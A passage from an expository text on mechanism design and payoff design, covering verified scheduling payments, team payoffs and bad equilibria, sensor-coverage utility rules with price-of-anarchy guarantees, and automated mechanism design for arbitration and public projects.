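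Verification also requires the designer to know what an hour of work costs each firm, because the payment has to cancel that cost exactly. As in large VCG auctions, finding the best outcome can be infeasible, and using an approximate method with the same payments removes the incentive for honesty. For a fixed number of machines and job times within known limits, Nisan and Ronen avoid this problem by rounding the times before calculating the schedule and the bonus. The method finds the best schedule for the rounded times, so the proof of honesty still holds, and finer rounding brings the real makespan as close to the best as the designer likes.

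### Machines that the designer owns

If the designer owns the machines, none of these payments are necessary. The designer gives every machine's program the team payoff, which is the negative of the makespan, and a central program computes the schedule from their reports. Like the two controllers of the street lamp, the machines' programs gain nothing by misreporting. The five machines finish in 1.01 hours. The verification mechanism gives firms almost the same payoff, but it has to observe their work and pay them for it.

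A central program may not be able to handle a very large number of jobs. The designer could instead give each job its own program to choose a machine, and again use the team payoff. The best schedule is then an equilibrium, but worse schedules can be equilibria too.

Suppose two equal machines have to do jobs of length 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Putting the 3s on one machine and the 2s on the other gives both a load of 6. But the programs might settle on 3 + 2 + 2 on one machine and 3 + 2 on the other, with loads of 7 and 5. Moving a job of length 2 from the busier machine gives loads of 5 and 7, which is no better, and every other single move makes things worse. To reach 6 and 6, two jobs would have to move at once, a 3 from the busier machine and a 2 from the other. A difference utility has the same equilibria, so the programs could still settle on 7 and 5.

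With more machines, the team payoff can also fail to reward useful moves. If ten machines have ten one-hour jobs and two of them have five jobs each, the makespan is 5 hours. Moving one job to an idle machine improves the schedule, but the other busy machine still needs 5 hours, so the payoff stays the same.

For equal machines, the designer can solve this second problem by having the programs minimise the sum of the squared loads instead. If a job of length $p$ moves from a machine with load $a$ to one with load $b$, that sum changes by

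$$(a-p)^2 + (b+p)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2p(b+p-a).$$

The sum falls exactly when the job's new machine ends up with a smaller load than its old one had before the move. Any single move that changes the makespan changes the sum in the same direction, so the new payoff changes whether a job gains from a move only when the move leaves the makespan unchanged.

It also guarantees that the makespan at equilibrium is less than double the best possible. Let $L$ be the largest load at an equilibrium. If the busiest machine has only one job, no schedule has a shorter makespan. Otherwise, its shortest job takes at most $L/2$. That job gains nothing by moving, so every other machine must have a load of at least $L/2$. With $n$ machines, the total work is then at least $(n+1)L/2$, and in any schedule some machine must do at least $1/n$ of it. The makespan at equilibrium is therefore at most $2n/(n+1)$ times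 the best.

There is no such guarantee when the machines differ. Suppose machine 1 does job 1 in an hour and job 2 in 100 hours, and machine 2 does the reverse. If each job is on the wrong machine, the makespan is 100 hours. If one job moved alone, it would queue with the other, and the makespan would rise to 101 hours. The programs are therefore at an equilibrium, even though it takes 100 times as long as the best schedule. Firms under MinWork would reach the best schedule in this case, because each job would go to the machine that does it fastest. So letting the designer write the agents' goals does not always lead to a better result. If the programs choose actions themselves, the designer also needs some way to move them out of bad equilibria.

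### Tumer and Wolpert's argument

Tumer and Wolpert argue that mechanism design deals with only a narrow class of payoffs. In their description, an agent's private utility usually has the form

$$g_i = u_i\big(x_i,\, T_i(y_i)\big).$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's inherent utility, which the designer cannot change. The variables $x_i$ matter to the agent but are not set by the mechanism. The mechanism is the function $T_i$, which turns variables $y_i$, such as everybody's bids, into something the agent cares about. In an auction, $T_i$ determines how much the bidder's money changes and whether the bidder gets the item, while $x_i$ describes how much the bidder wants the item compared with money.

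The designer can usually choose only $T_i$, and the form of $u_i$ and the variables that enter each function are already fixed. Often the designer must also use the same $T$ for everyone, so that two bidders who exchanged bids would also exchange results. In that case, the designer can tailor $T_i$ to what a particular agent wants only through that agent's bids. The world utility may also depend on variables that are not in the agent's payoff. For example, the makespan depends on how long the other firms work, but a firm doesn't care about that.

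Payoff design drops all these limits and lets the designer choose the whole function $g_i$. Tumer and Wolpert say the limits hold in only a small subset of potential computational problems and are a severe handicap in the rest. They add that without some limits of this kind, the team payoff would make the analysis trivial.

In the scheduling problem, requiring the same $T$ for everyone does not worsen the worst-case guarantee. Other researchers had already proved the bound of $n$ for *anonymous* mechanisms, which treat all firms alike, and the 2023 proof shows that mechanisms that treat firms differently cannot guarantee anything better. Mechanism design doesn't always require the same $T$ for everyone. For example, the street-lamp council could choose Ben in advance to receive all the refunds.

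The choice of variables matters much more. Verification adds the observed times to $y_i$ without changing each firm's inherent utility. This alone lowers the worst case from $n$ times the best makespan to the best makespan itself. So in this problem, the designer could get the best makespan by observing more of what the firms did, without controlling what they wanted.

### Which goals payments can serve

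When a designer cannot observe anything beyond the reports, the agents' possible preferences determine which goals are achievable. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, presents the main result, *Roberts's theorem*. Suppose there are at least three possible decisions, each of them is the outcome for some reports, and agents may have any values for them. Then every deterministic mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy picks a decision $d$ that maximises

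$$c_d + \sum_i k_i\, v_i(d),$$

where the designer fixes the weights $k_i$ and the bonuses $c_d$ in advance. For example, a council that wanted to count Ben's value double could pay Ada twice the value Ben reports and pay Ben half the value Ada reports. Each of them would then want to maximise the weighted sum.

Under Roberts's conditions, other goals cannot be achieved, such as maximizing the worst-off agent's value. Suppose Jan and Kim's town will build either a park or a pool, and the council wants to maximize the lower of their two values. Kim values the park at 10 and the pool at 4.

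| Jan's value for the park | Jan's value for the pool | Lower value, park | Lower value, pool | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | pool |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | park |

With Kim's report fixed, the council can only set how much more Jan receives with the park than with the pool. If Jan values the park at 3 and the pool at 5, this extra amount must be at most 2, or he will claim 6 and 9 to get the park. If he values them at 6 and 9, it must be at least 3, or he will claim 3 and 5 to get the pool. No payment satisfies both conditions.

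Nisan points out that the limits are much looser when each agent's private information is a single number, such as the value of winning. A mechanism can then make honesty a dominant strategy and still maximise the lowest value or the sum of the squared values. The scheduling problem lies between this case and the one Roberts's theorem covers. The theorem doesn't apply because firms care only about their own jobs and their times add up, so the Nisan-Ronen conjecture needed its own proof.

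Payoff design has no comparable theorem, because the designer can write any world utility into the programs. This does not guarantee that the programs will reach its maximum.

### When money does not work as assumed

All these payments depend on quasilinear preferences. Without money, even less is possible. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* applies to votes between three or more options where voters may rank the options in any order and each option can win. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the voting rule always picks the favourite of one particular voter, called the dictator.

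In ordinary voting, a person can sometimes get a better result by voting dishonestly. Suppose two of five voters put a park first, two put a pool first, and the fifth wants a library but prefers the pool to the park. The option with the most votes wins, and the park wins ties. If everyone is honest, the park wins, but the fifth voter can get the pool by voting for it instead of the library.

Nisan derives the theorem from an earlier result by Kenneth Arrow. He starts with any rule under which honesty is always best, and compares two options by moving both to the top of every voter's ranking and seeing which one the rule picks. Comparing every pair this way produces a collective ranking that follows the voters whenever they all agree, and in which the order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only way to get such a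 ranking is to always copy the same voter's.

Payments avoid this result because they restrict preferences. Everyone wants more money, and the designer knows how they trade it against other things. A designer who writes the programs' goals restricts preferences even further. Programs that all have the team payoff rank the outcomes the same way, so it doesn't matter which one is the dictator.

Even where payments are possible, agents may not have enough cash. When Ada reports 6 and Ben reports −7, the Clarke mechanism charges Ben 6. Suppose he has only 4. The council could lower the charge to 4. With the original figures this would still work, because if Ben would lose only 3 from the lamp, he would rather have it than pay 4 to block it. But if his loss could also be 5, he would claim 7 and pay 4 to block the lamp, even though Ada would gain more from it than he would lose. The council could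 instead count his loss as no more than the 4 he can pay, but then it would build the lamp even when Ada would gain 6 and Ben would lose 7.

Other payment rules shift the need for cash to someone else. With $h_i = 0$, Ben never pays, but the council needs an outsider to supply 3 at (6, −3). Under AGV-Arrow, Ben never pays either, but Ada may need 4.5 in cash. The scheduling programs' payoffs are not money, so the supply cannot run out.

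Risk aversion affects AGV-Arrow more than Groves mechanisms. If Ada values the lamp at 2, honesty leaves her with 0 or −3 under AGV-Arrow, depending on Ben's report, while claiming 6 leaves her with −1.5 or −2.5. Honesty is better on average, but its worst outcome is lower, so a cautious enough Ada would lie. Under a Groves mechanism, honesty is best whatever Ben reports, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter. The same distinction applies to the scheduling lotteries. Those that are truthful only in expectation rely on firms caring about average payoffs, while Nisan and Ronen's coin-tossing mechanism for two machines works for cautious firms too.

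Honest reporting may also stop being best under the Groves rule when agents have information about each other's values. Nisan's example is an auction of bonds, which are worth the same to every bidder, although nobody knows exactly how much. Suppose the bonds are worth 100 and five bidders estimate their value at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If they all bid their estimates in a second-price auction, which follows the Groves rule, the most optimistic bidder wins, pays 110 and loses 10. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and bidders who understand it bid less than their estimates. Programs with a team payoff don't have this problem, because a program with information about another's task has no reason to hide it.

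### The reply from mechanism design

An economist could answer that Tumer and Wolpert avoid these limits by assuming away the problem mechanism design exists to solve. The formula includes the firms' inherent utility because the firms have goals of their own. A designer can send a firm a program written to minimise the makespan, but the firm will replace it with one that makes more money.

Nisan and Ronen began from the concern that computers on the internet belong to different people and organisations, and will probably do what is best for their owners. A designer of an internet protocol therefore cannot assume that every computer will follow it. From this point of view, the factor of $n$ is a worst-case measure of what the designer may lose because other people own the machines and nobody can check their work, rather than a defect of mechanism design.

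Wolpert and Tumer accept part of this. Their list of possible applications includes road and air traffic, where they note that the agents are people whose relatively inflexible preferences the designer must respect. They compare such cases with antitrust law, which can only add penalties to goals that companies already have. They claim that the designer of an artificial system usually has more freedom than a regulator.

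Tumer and Wolpert's criticism is strong where that is true. An engineer who owns all five machines but auctions the jobs among them with MinWork will wait 5 hours instead of 1.01, to guard against false reports that the programs have no incentive to make. But the claim that the limits apply to only a small subset of computational problems depends on how many systems have a single owner, which Tumer and Wolpert don't try to count.

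Owning the machines may not be enough, either. Suppose a company runs a data centre with its own scheduling programs and asks customers how urgent their jobs are. The world utility counts an hour's delay to an urgent job ten times as heavily as an hour's delay to an ordinary one. If calling a job urgent is free, every customer will do it, just as Ada and Ben exaggerated when the council asked them. The programs will then maximise a world utility based on false figures. The company has to charge for urgency to get true ones, so it still needs mechanism design.

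## Sensors covering an area: payoffs and payments found by computation

The programs that chose machines for their jobs could get stuck at a schedule 100 times as long as the best one, although they all pursued the designer's goal. Engineers who design payoffs for sensors or robots therefore ask how bad an equilibrium can be, and some compute payoffs that give a better guarantee on the worst equilibrium.

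Suppose two identical sensors can each watch either a harbour or a car park. Watching the harbour is worth 1 and watching the car park 0.4. A second sensor in the same place adds nothing, so the best arrangement is one sensor in each place, for a total of 1.4.

If sensors in the same place split its value equally, both stay at the harbour. Each gets 0.5 there and would get only 0.4 at the car park, so the total is 1. If the designer instead sets each sensor's payoff to its marginal contribution, the wonderful life utility from the bar example, a sensor that shares the harbour gets 0. One of them therefore moves to the car park for 0.4, and the total rises to 1.4. But the payoffs no longer always add up to the value produced, since they total 0 when both sensors are at the harbour and produce 1.

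### Potential games and the quality of equilibria

Both payoff rules create a *potential game*. Such a game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. When the agents' actions maximise the potential, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, so a potential game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium.

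Under marginal contributions, the potential is the world utility. Under equal shares, the first sensor in a place adds the place's full value to the potential, the second adds half of it, the third adds a third, and so on.

| Arrangement | Total value | Potential under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| both at the harbour | 1 | 1.5 |
| one in each place | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| both at the car park | 0.4 | 0.6 |

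So sensors with equal shares do maximise something, but it is the wrong function.

The *price of anarchy* is the total value at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible total. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves the best possible total, though some authors use the inverse ratios. With equal shares, the sensors have only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With marginal contributions, both are 1.

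A designer often has to choose the payoffs before knowing what each place is worth or which places each sensor can reach. The price of anarchy is then the worst case across a whole class of problems. Marden and Wierman (2008), in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, study problems with diminishing returns, where an agent never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. Payoffs equal to marginal contributions guarantee at least half of the best total in these problems, and so do equal shares if the agents are identical. Even the best known centralised algorithms guarantee only $1-1/e$ of the best total, or about 63%, because the best arrangement is hard to find.

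Typical results can be much better than the guarantee. Marden and Wierman simulated 100 sensors that each chose one of 25 sectors and detected an event there with probability 0.25. With equal shares, the sensors settled at a total of 11.46, about 89% of the best possible 12.81, although the paper gives the ratio as 0.936. Their formula for identical sensors guarantees only about 54% in this case.

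### When payoffs must add up to the value produced

Equal shares can fail completely if the agents differ. In an example from Marden and Wierman, two agents choose between two jobs that produce the following values:

| | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Job 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

If both do job 1, each gets 3, so agent 1 leaves for job 2 and gets 5. Agent 2 then follows, because half of 10 is more than the 4 it gets alone at job 1. Agent 1 still gets 5, so it goes back to job 1, where it gets 6 alone. Agent 2 now gets only 1 at job 2, so it goes back too, and the cycle starts again. There is no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one job.

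This is fixed if each agent's payoff is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of arrival. At job 2, agent 1 adds 5 if it arrives first and 9 if it arrives second, so it gets 7 and agent 2 gets 3. If both choose job 1, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 2. Agent 1 now always prefers job 2, and agent 2 then prefers job 1, where it gets 4 on its own. This is an equilibrium, and the payoffs add up to the 9 that the agents produce. Gopalakrishnan (2013) mentions weighted versions of the Shapley value that also guarantee an equilibrium and payoffs that add up to what the agents produce.

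The best total, however, is 10, with both agents at job 2. Payoffs equal to marginal contributions would lead them to choose it. Agent 1 would receive 9 and agent 2 would receive 5, so the payoffs would total 14, more than the 10 in value.

This is a general conflict. In *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, Marden and Wierman (2009) prove that budget-balanced payoffs cannot guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. Their 2013 paper, *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, states the result for payoffs that are local and scalable as well as budget-balanced. They add that guaranteeing an equilibrium with such payoffs requires computing Shapley values. This can take too long in large systems, because the formula sums over every possible group of agents, and 20 agents form more than a million groups.

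The two sensors show why the best arrangement may be unstable. Suppose the payoffs in each place depend only on who is there and add up to the place's value. If both sensors watch the harbour, at least one of them must get 0.5 or more. Suppose that sensor can also reach the car park, but the other can only watch the harbour. The designer wants the mobile sensor at the car park, but it gets 0.4 there and would get at least 0.5 if it returned to the harbour. Favouring one sensor doesn't help, because the designer must set the payoffs before knowing which one is mobile.

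The argument fails if payoffs can depend on what happens elsewhere. Each sensor could receive half of the total value, so the payoffs would sum to that value and the best arrangement would be an equilibrium. But every sensor would then need to know what all the others are doing, and it would face the noise that makes team payoffs hard to learn from. Marden and Wierman instead propose letting payoffs depend on an additional *state*. For example, the state could record which sensor arrived first, and that sensor could get the harbour's whole value, so the mobile sensor would gain nothing by returning.

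Groves mechanisms face a similar balance problem. Suppose each sensor has a difference utility $G - D_i$, where $D_i$ depends only on the other sensor's action. If the two payoffs add up to $G$, then

$$G(z_1, z_2) = D_1(z_2) + D_2(z_1).$$

The calculation that ruled out balanced Groves payments for the street lamp also rules this out. $G$ sums to 1.4 over the two arrangements with the sensors together and to 2.8 over the two with them apart, but the $D$ terms would require the two sums to be equal.

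A designer of programs can avoid the problem by scaling the payoffs, for example by giving each sensor half of the total. A Groves mechanism can't do this because Ada already gets the full value of her lamp, so the payment has to include Ben's full value too.

Balance also matters less for programs, since nobody has to fund their payoffs. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) calls balance unwarranted in such systems and reports that dropping it improves performance. In *Compensation Design* (2026), the requirement can't be dropped, because the designer pays real money from a limited budget to agents with private costs. With Shapley payments, there may then be no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one action.

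### Computing the payoff rule with the best guarantee

Once payoffs no longer have to balance, the designer can solve for the sharing rule. Let $f(k)$ be the fraction of a place's value that each sensor gets when $k$ sensors watch it, with $f(1) = 1$. Equal shares mean $f(k) = 1/k$, and marginal contributions mean $f(k) = 0$ for $k \geq 2$. From here on, a sensor may be able to watch several places at once.

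With two sensors, the only unknown is $x = f(2)$. Two kinds of trap pull it in opposite directions:

- *Crowding.* The harbour is worth 1 and the car park slightly less than $x$. Both sensors stay at the harbour, and the total is 1 instead of almost $1+x$.
- *Failure to swap.* One sensor watches the north gate and the other the south gate, each worth 1. Either sensor could turn to watch the other gate plus a yard of its own worth $1-x$. A sensor that turns alone gets $x + (1-x) = 1$, which is no improvement. Both therefore stay put and produce 2, although they would produce $4-2x$ if they both turned.

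The sensors reach a fraction $1/(1+x)$ of the best total in the crowding trap and $1/(2-x)$ in the swapping trap. Raising $x$ lowers the first fraction and raises the second. Both equal 2/3 at $x = 1/2$, so equal shares are the best rule for two sensors.

For up to $n$ sensors, the designer looks for the smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies

$$k f(k) - f(k+1) \le \kappa \quad (k = 1, \dots, n-1), \qquad (n-1) f(n) \le \kappa,$$

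where $f$ never rises as the number of sensors grows. Every equilibrium then reaches at least $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the best total.

At an equilibrium, no sensor gains by switching alone to its position in the best arrangement, so the sensors' losses from such switches add up to at least zero. A place worth $v$ with $k$ sensors at the equilibrium and $m$ different sensors in the best arrangement contributes $v[k f(k) - m f(k+1)]$ to this sum.

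- If the equilibrium misses the place and the best arrangement covers it, the contribution is at most $-v$.
- If both cover it, the contribution is at most $\kappa v$.
- If only the equilibrium covers it, the contribution is at most $(1+\kappa)v$.

Since the sum can't be negative, the value the equilibrium misses is at most $\kappa$ times the value that both arrangements cover, plus $1+\kappa$ times the value that only the equilibrium covers. The best total is therefore at most $1+\kappa$ times the equilibrium total. Sensors that watch a place in both arrangements only tighten these limits. The separate condition for $f(n)$ applies when all $n$ sensors are already in one place and no other sensor can join.

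The unknowns appear only in sums with fixed coefficients, so this is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. For three sensors, the solution is $f(2) = 3/7$, $f(3) = 2/7$ and $\kappa = 4/7$. Two or three sensors in one place then together receive only 6/7 of that place's value. If the number of sensors has no limit, the first three of the best fractions are 1, 0.418 and 0.254, and the guarantee is $1-1/e$.

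| Number of sensors | Equal shares | Marginal contributions | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 64% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% | 63% |
| no limit | 50% | 50% | 63% |

Martin Gairing found payoffs with the $1-1/e$ guarantee for coverage problems. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) cites this result as an example of what payoff design can achieve. Once sensors following these payoffs reach an equilibrium, they can match the guarantee of the best known centralised algorithms.

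*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) extends the method to any problem in which a resource's value depends on how many agents use it. In one example, vehicles attack targets and each attack succeeds with some probability, so a second vehicle adds something, but less than the first. Marginal contributions guarantee only half of the best total here too. Given the resources' possible value functions and the maximum number of agents, $n$, a linear program finds the best rule, varying only what an agent receives at each level of use. The program has $n+1$ unknowns and roughly $n^2$ conditions, however many options each agent has.

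Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the guarantee improves when agents pursue something other than the system's objective, which seems to conflict with the advice to make payoffs factored. An older method of finding guarantees, called smoothness, obscured this possibility. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that smoothness favours budget-balanced payoffs, even though some payoffs that distribute less than the full value have better guarantees.

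The guarantee doesn't cover how long agents take to reach an equilibrium, and Paccagnan and colleagues note that finding one can be intractable in general. The best rule also depends on what agents can observe. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* gives linear programs for agents that see only some of the others, and shows that marginal contributions are optimal in a network with "blind" agents.

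### A better worst case can mean a worse best case

The rule with the best guarantee can do worse than another rule on a particular problem. If the harbour is worth 1 and the car park 0.4, the rule with the best guarantee for two sensors keeps both at the harbour, while marginal contributions lead to the best arrangement.

*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* studies this trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability. With two sensors, the price of anarchy is $1/(2-x)$ for $x$ up to 1/2, because of the swapping trap, and the price of stability is $1/(1+x)$, because the sensors have no better equilibrium in the crowding trap.

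| Fraction each gets when two share, $x$ | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (marginal contribution) | 50% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 57% | 80% |
| 1/2 (equal share) | 67% | 67% |

The three-sensor rule has the same drawback. If the harbour is worth 1 and two other places are each worth slightly less than 2/7, the only equilibrium has all three sensors at the harbour. It achieves about 7/11 of the best total, which is the rule's worst-case guarantee.

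Which ratio matters more depends on how much control the designer has. A designer who can restart the sensors from many arrangements and keep the best result may prefer marginal contributions, while one who has to accept the first equilibrium the sensors reach has more reason to want a better worst case.

### Guarantees that change with the units

When the designer measures success by the sum of the agents' own utilities, the guarantee also depends on the units of those utilities. Suppose two drivers can each yield or push ahead. If both yield, each gets 3, and if both push, each gets 2. If only one pushes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. In the only equilibrium, both push and their total is 4, while the highest possible total is 6.

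Multiplying the first driver's payoffs by 3 gives neither driver a reason to behave differently, but the equilibrium total becomes 8. The best total becomes 13, reached when the first driver pushes and the other yields. The price of anarchy falls from 0.67 to 0.62, although only the units have changed. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example with these ratios, written as 3/2 and 13/8. They object that standard game theory leaves the scale and starting point of each player's utility arbitrary, so a payoff rule that is optimal under one choice of units may not be optimal under another.

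Their alternative is *Nash welfare*, the product of the players' gains over a fallback outcome. In the example, the equilibrium achieves 4/9 of the best possible product both before and after the change. But the designer has to choose a fallback that is worse for everyone, and the basic version of the measure gives equal value to doubling any player's gain.

The objection doesn't affect the two sensors. The values of the harbour and the car park determine their world utility, so tripling one sensor's payoff doesn't change it. Assuming quasilinear preferences also avoids the problem, because money then measures everyone's utility on the same scale. The objection matters most when a designer adds up the utilities of people, such as drivers, without a common unit.

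### Letting a program design the mechanism

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced *automated mechanism design* in 2002. The designer has a program find a mechanism for the problem at hand, instead of proving that a formula works for a whole class of problems. The program varies the decisions and payments and takes what the agents want as given, unlike the searches above, which vary what the agents want for a given world utility.

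*Automated Mechanism Design* (Sandholm, 2003) lists the program's inputs: the possible decisions, each agent's possible types and their probabilities, the value of every decision to every type, and the designer's objective. For every combination of reported types, the program chooses a decision and possibly payments. These choices must satisfy a truthfulness condition, either dominant-strategy or Bayesian, and usually a participation constraint.

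In one of Sandholm's examples, a divorcing couple owns a painting and an arbitrator must decide who gets it. Each spouse has a 20% chance of being strongly attached to it. An attached spouse values owning the painting at 100, and an indifferent one values it at 2. Joint ownership is worth half as much to each of them, and burning the painting is worth −10 to both. Payments are not allowed.

If the arbitrator knew the spouses' types, the best decisions would produce an average total of 37.3. If honesty has to be a dominant strategy and the arbitrator can't use lotteries, the best the program can do is always give the painting to the same spouse, which produces an average of 21.6.

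With Bayesian honesty, the computed rule is stranger. The spouses share the painting if both say they are indifferent, and a spouse who alone claims to be attached gets it. If both claim to be attached, the arbitrator burns it. An indifferent spouse then averages 0.8 by telling the truth and −0.4 by lying. Both spouses are attached only 4% of the time, so the average total rises to 32.5. With lotteries, the arbitrator burns the painting in only about 45% of those cases, and the average total rises to 35.1. If the spouses could pay each other and had to take part, the AGV-Arrow mechanism would reach the full 37.3 without burning anything.

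Lotteries also make the search much easier. The unknowns are then the probabilities of each decision for each pair of reports. An agent's expected payoff is a sum of these probabilities weighted by known values, so every truthfulness and participation condition is linear. If the objective is an average total, it is linear too, and the search only requires solving a linear program. Without lotteries, each probability must be 0 or 1. If two agents have ten types each and there are ten possible decisions, the linear program has 1,000 unknown probabilities, but there are $10^{100}$ possible decision tables without lotteries.

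Sandholm reports that finding the best deterministic mechanism is *NP-complete* in most versions of the problem, even with a single agent, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. One exception is maximising the sum of the agents' values when payments are possible, because the Clarke mechanism already does this. Allowing the mechanism to use lotteries keeps the problem manageable only if there are few agents, since the number of possible report combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

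One objection to the program is that the designer may not know the probabilities of the types, which it needs as input. Sandholm replies that a large company, for instance, knows a lot about its suppliers' costs and would be silly to ignore it. Another objection is that the rules the program produces can be long and unintuitive. He answers that agents need to know only that honesty is their best choice, but some laboratory subjects misreported under the Clarke mechanism, which suggests that people don't always recognise this.

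### Computed rules for public projects

Sandholm also used the program to design rules for deciding whether to build a bridge, counting any money that left the group as a loss. No money left the group under either Bayesian or dominant-strategy honesty. Under Bayesian honesty, the bridge was built exactly when it was worthwhile, and nobody ever lost by taking part. Under dominant-strategy honesty, the decision was sometimes wrong.

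Sandholm presents the Bayesian result as a way around the impossibility theorems. The result relies on a finite list of types, as does the fixed price of 4 for the street lamp, and may not hold for types not on the list.

*Social Decision with Minimal Efficiency Loss* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2015) considers mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy, never need a subsidy and never leave anyone worse off. Its program needs only the lowest and highest value each agent could have for each decision. The program starts with a Groves mechanism and gives each decision a handicap $P_d$. The mechanism picks the decision with the highest total value after subtracting its handicap, and adjusts the payments to match. The handicaps are the bonuses from Roberts's theorem with the opposite sign. The program raises each handicap only until that decision can no longer cause a deficit.

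Suppose a project costs 1 and two residents each value it at between 0 and 1. The program applies a handicap of 1/2 to building, so the project goes ahead only if their values add up to at least 1.5. Each resident then pays 1.5 minus the other's value. Residents with values of 0.9 and 0.7 would pay 0.8 and 0.6, which more than covers the cost. If the values add up to just under 1.5, the residents miss a gain of almost 0.5.

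With $n$ residents, the largest possible loss is $(n-1)^2/n$ times the cost. Guo and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism with the same properties has a smaller maximum loss. With ten residents, however, the rule builds only if the total value is at least 9.1 times the cost.

A much simpler rule has the same worst case. Wang (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem*, describes a mechanism that asks every resident to pay an equal share and cancels the project if anyone refuses. Its largest loss occurs when one resident values the project at just under $1/n$ and all the others at 1. The lost gain is then almost

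$$(n-1) + \frac1n - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{n}.$$

With two residents whose values are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the equal-share rule also does better on average. Its expected gain is 0.125, while the handicap rule's is 0.083, even if the extra money the handicap rule collects is counted as a gain. So a program that minimises the worst-case loss can choose a rule that does worse on average than a simple one.

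Wang uses machine learning to search for better rules, including rules that charge more to people with high values. The set of all honest rules is hard to describe, and some descriptions have exponentially many parameters. Wang trains neural networks for several versions of the problem and also uses evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best candidates. The objectives include increasing the number of people who can use a project and reducing the expected delay before its release. Wang reports that the resulting rules outperform earlier ones designed by people or programs.

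In one application, the decision rule and the Clarke charges stay fixed, and a neural network computes how much money to return. Honesty remains a dominant strategy whatever the network learns, as long as an agent's refund doesn't depend on that agent's own report. It is harder to guarantee that there is no deficit, because total refunds must not exceed total charges for any combination of reports. Testing covers only a finite number of combinations, so the designer needs a proof that covers the rest.
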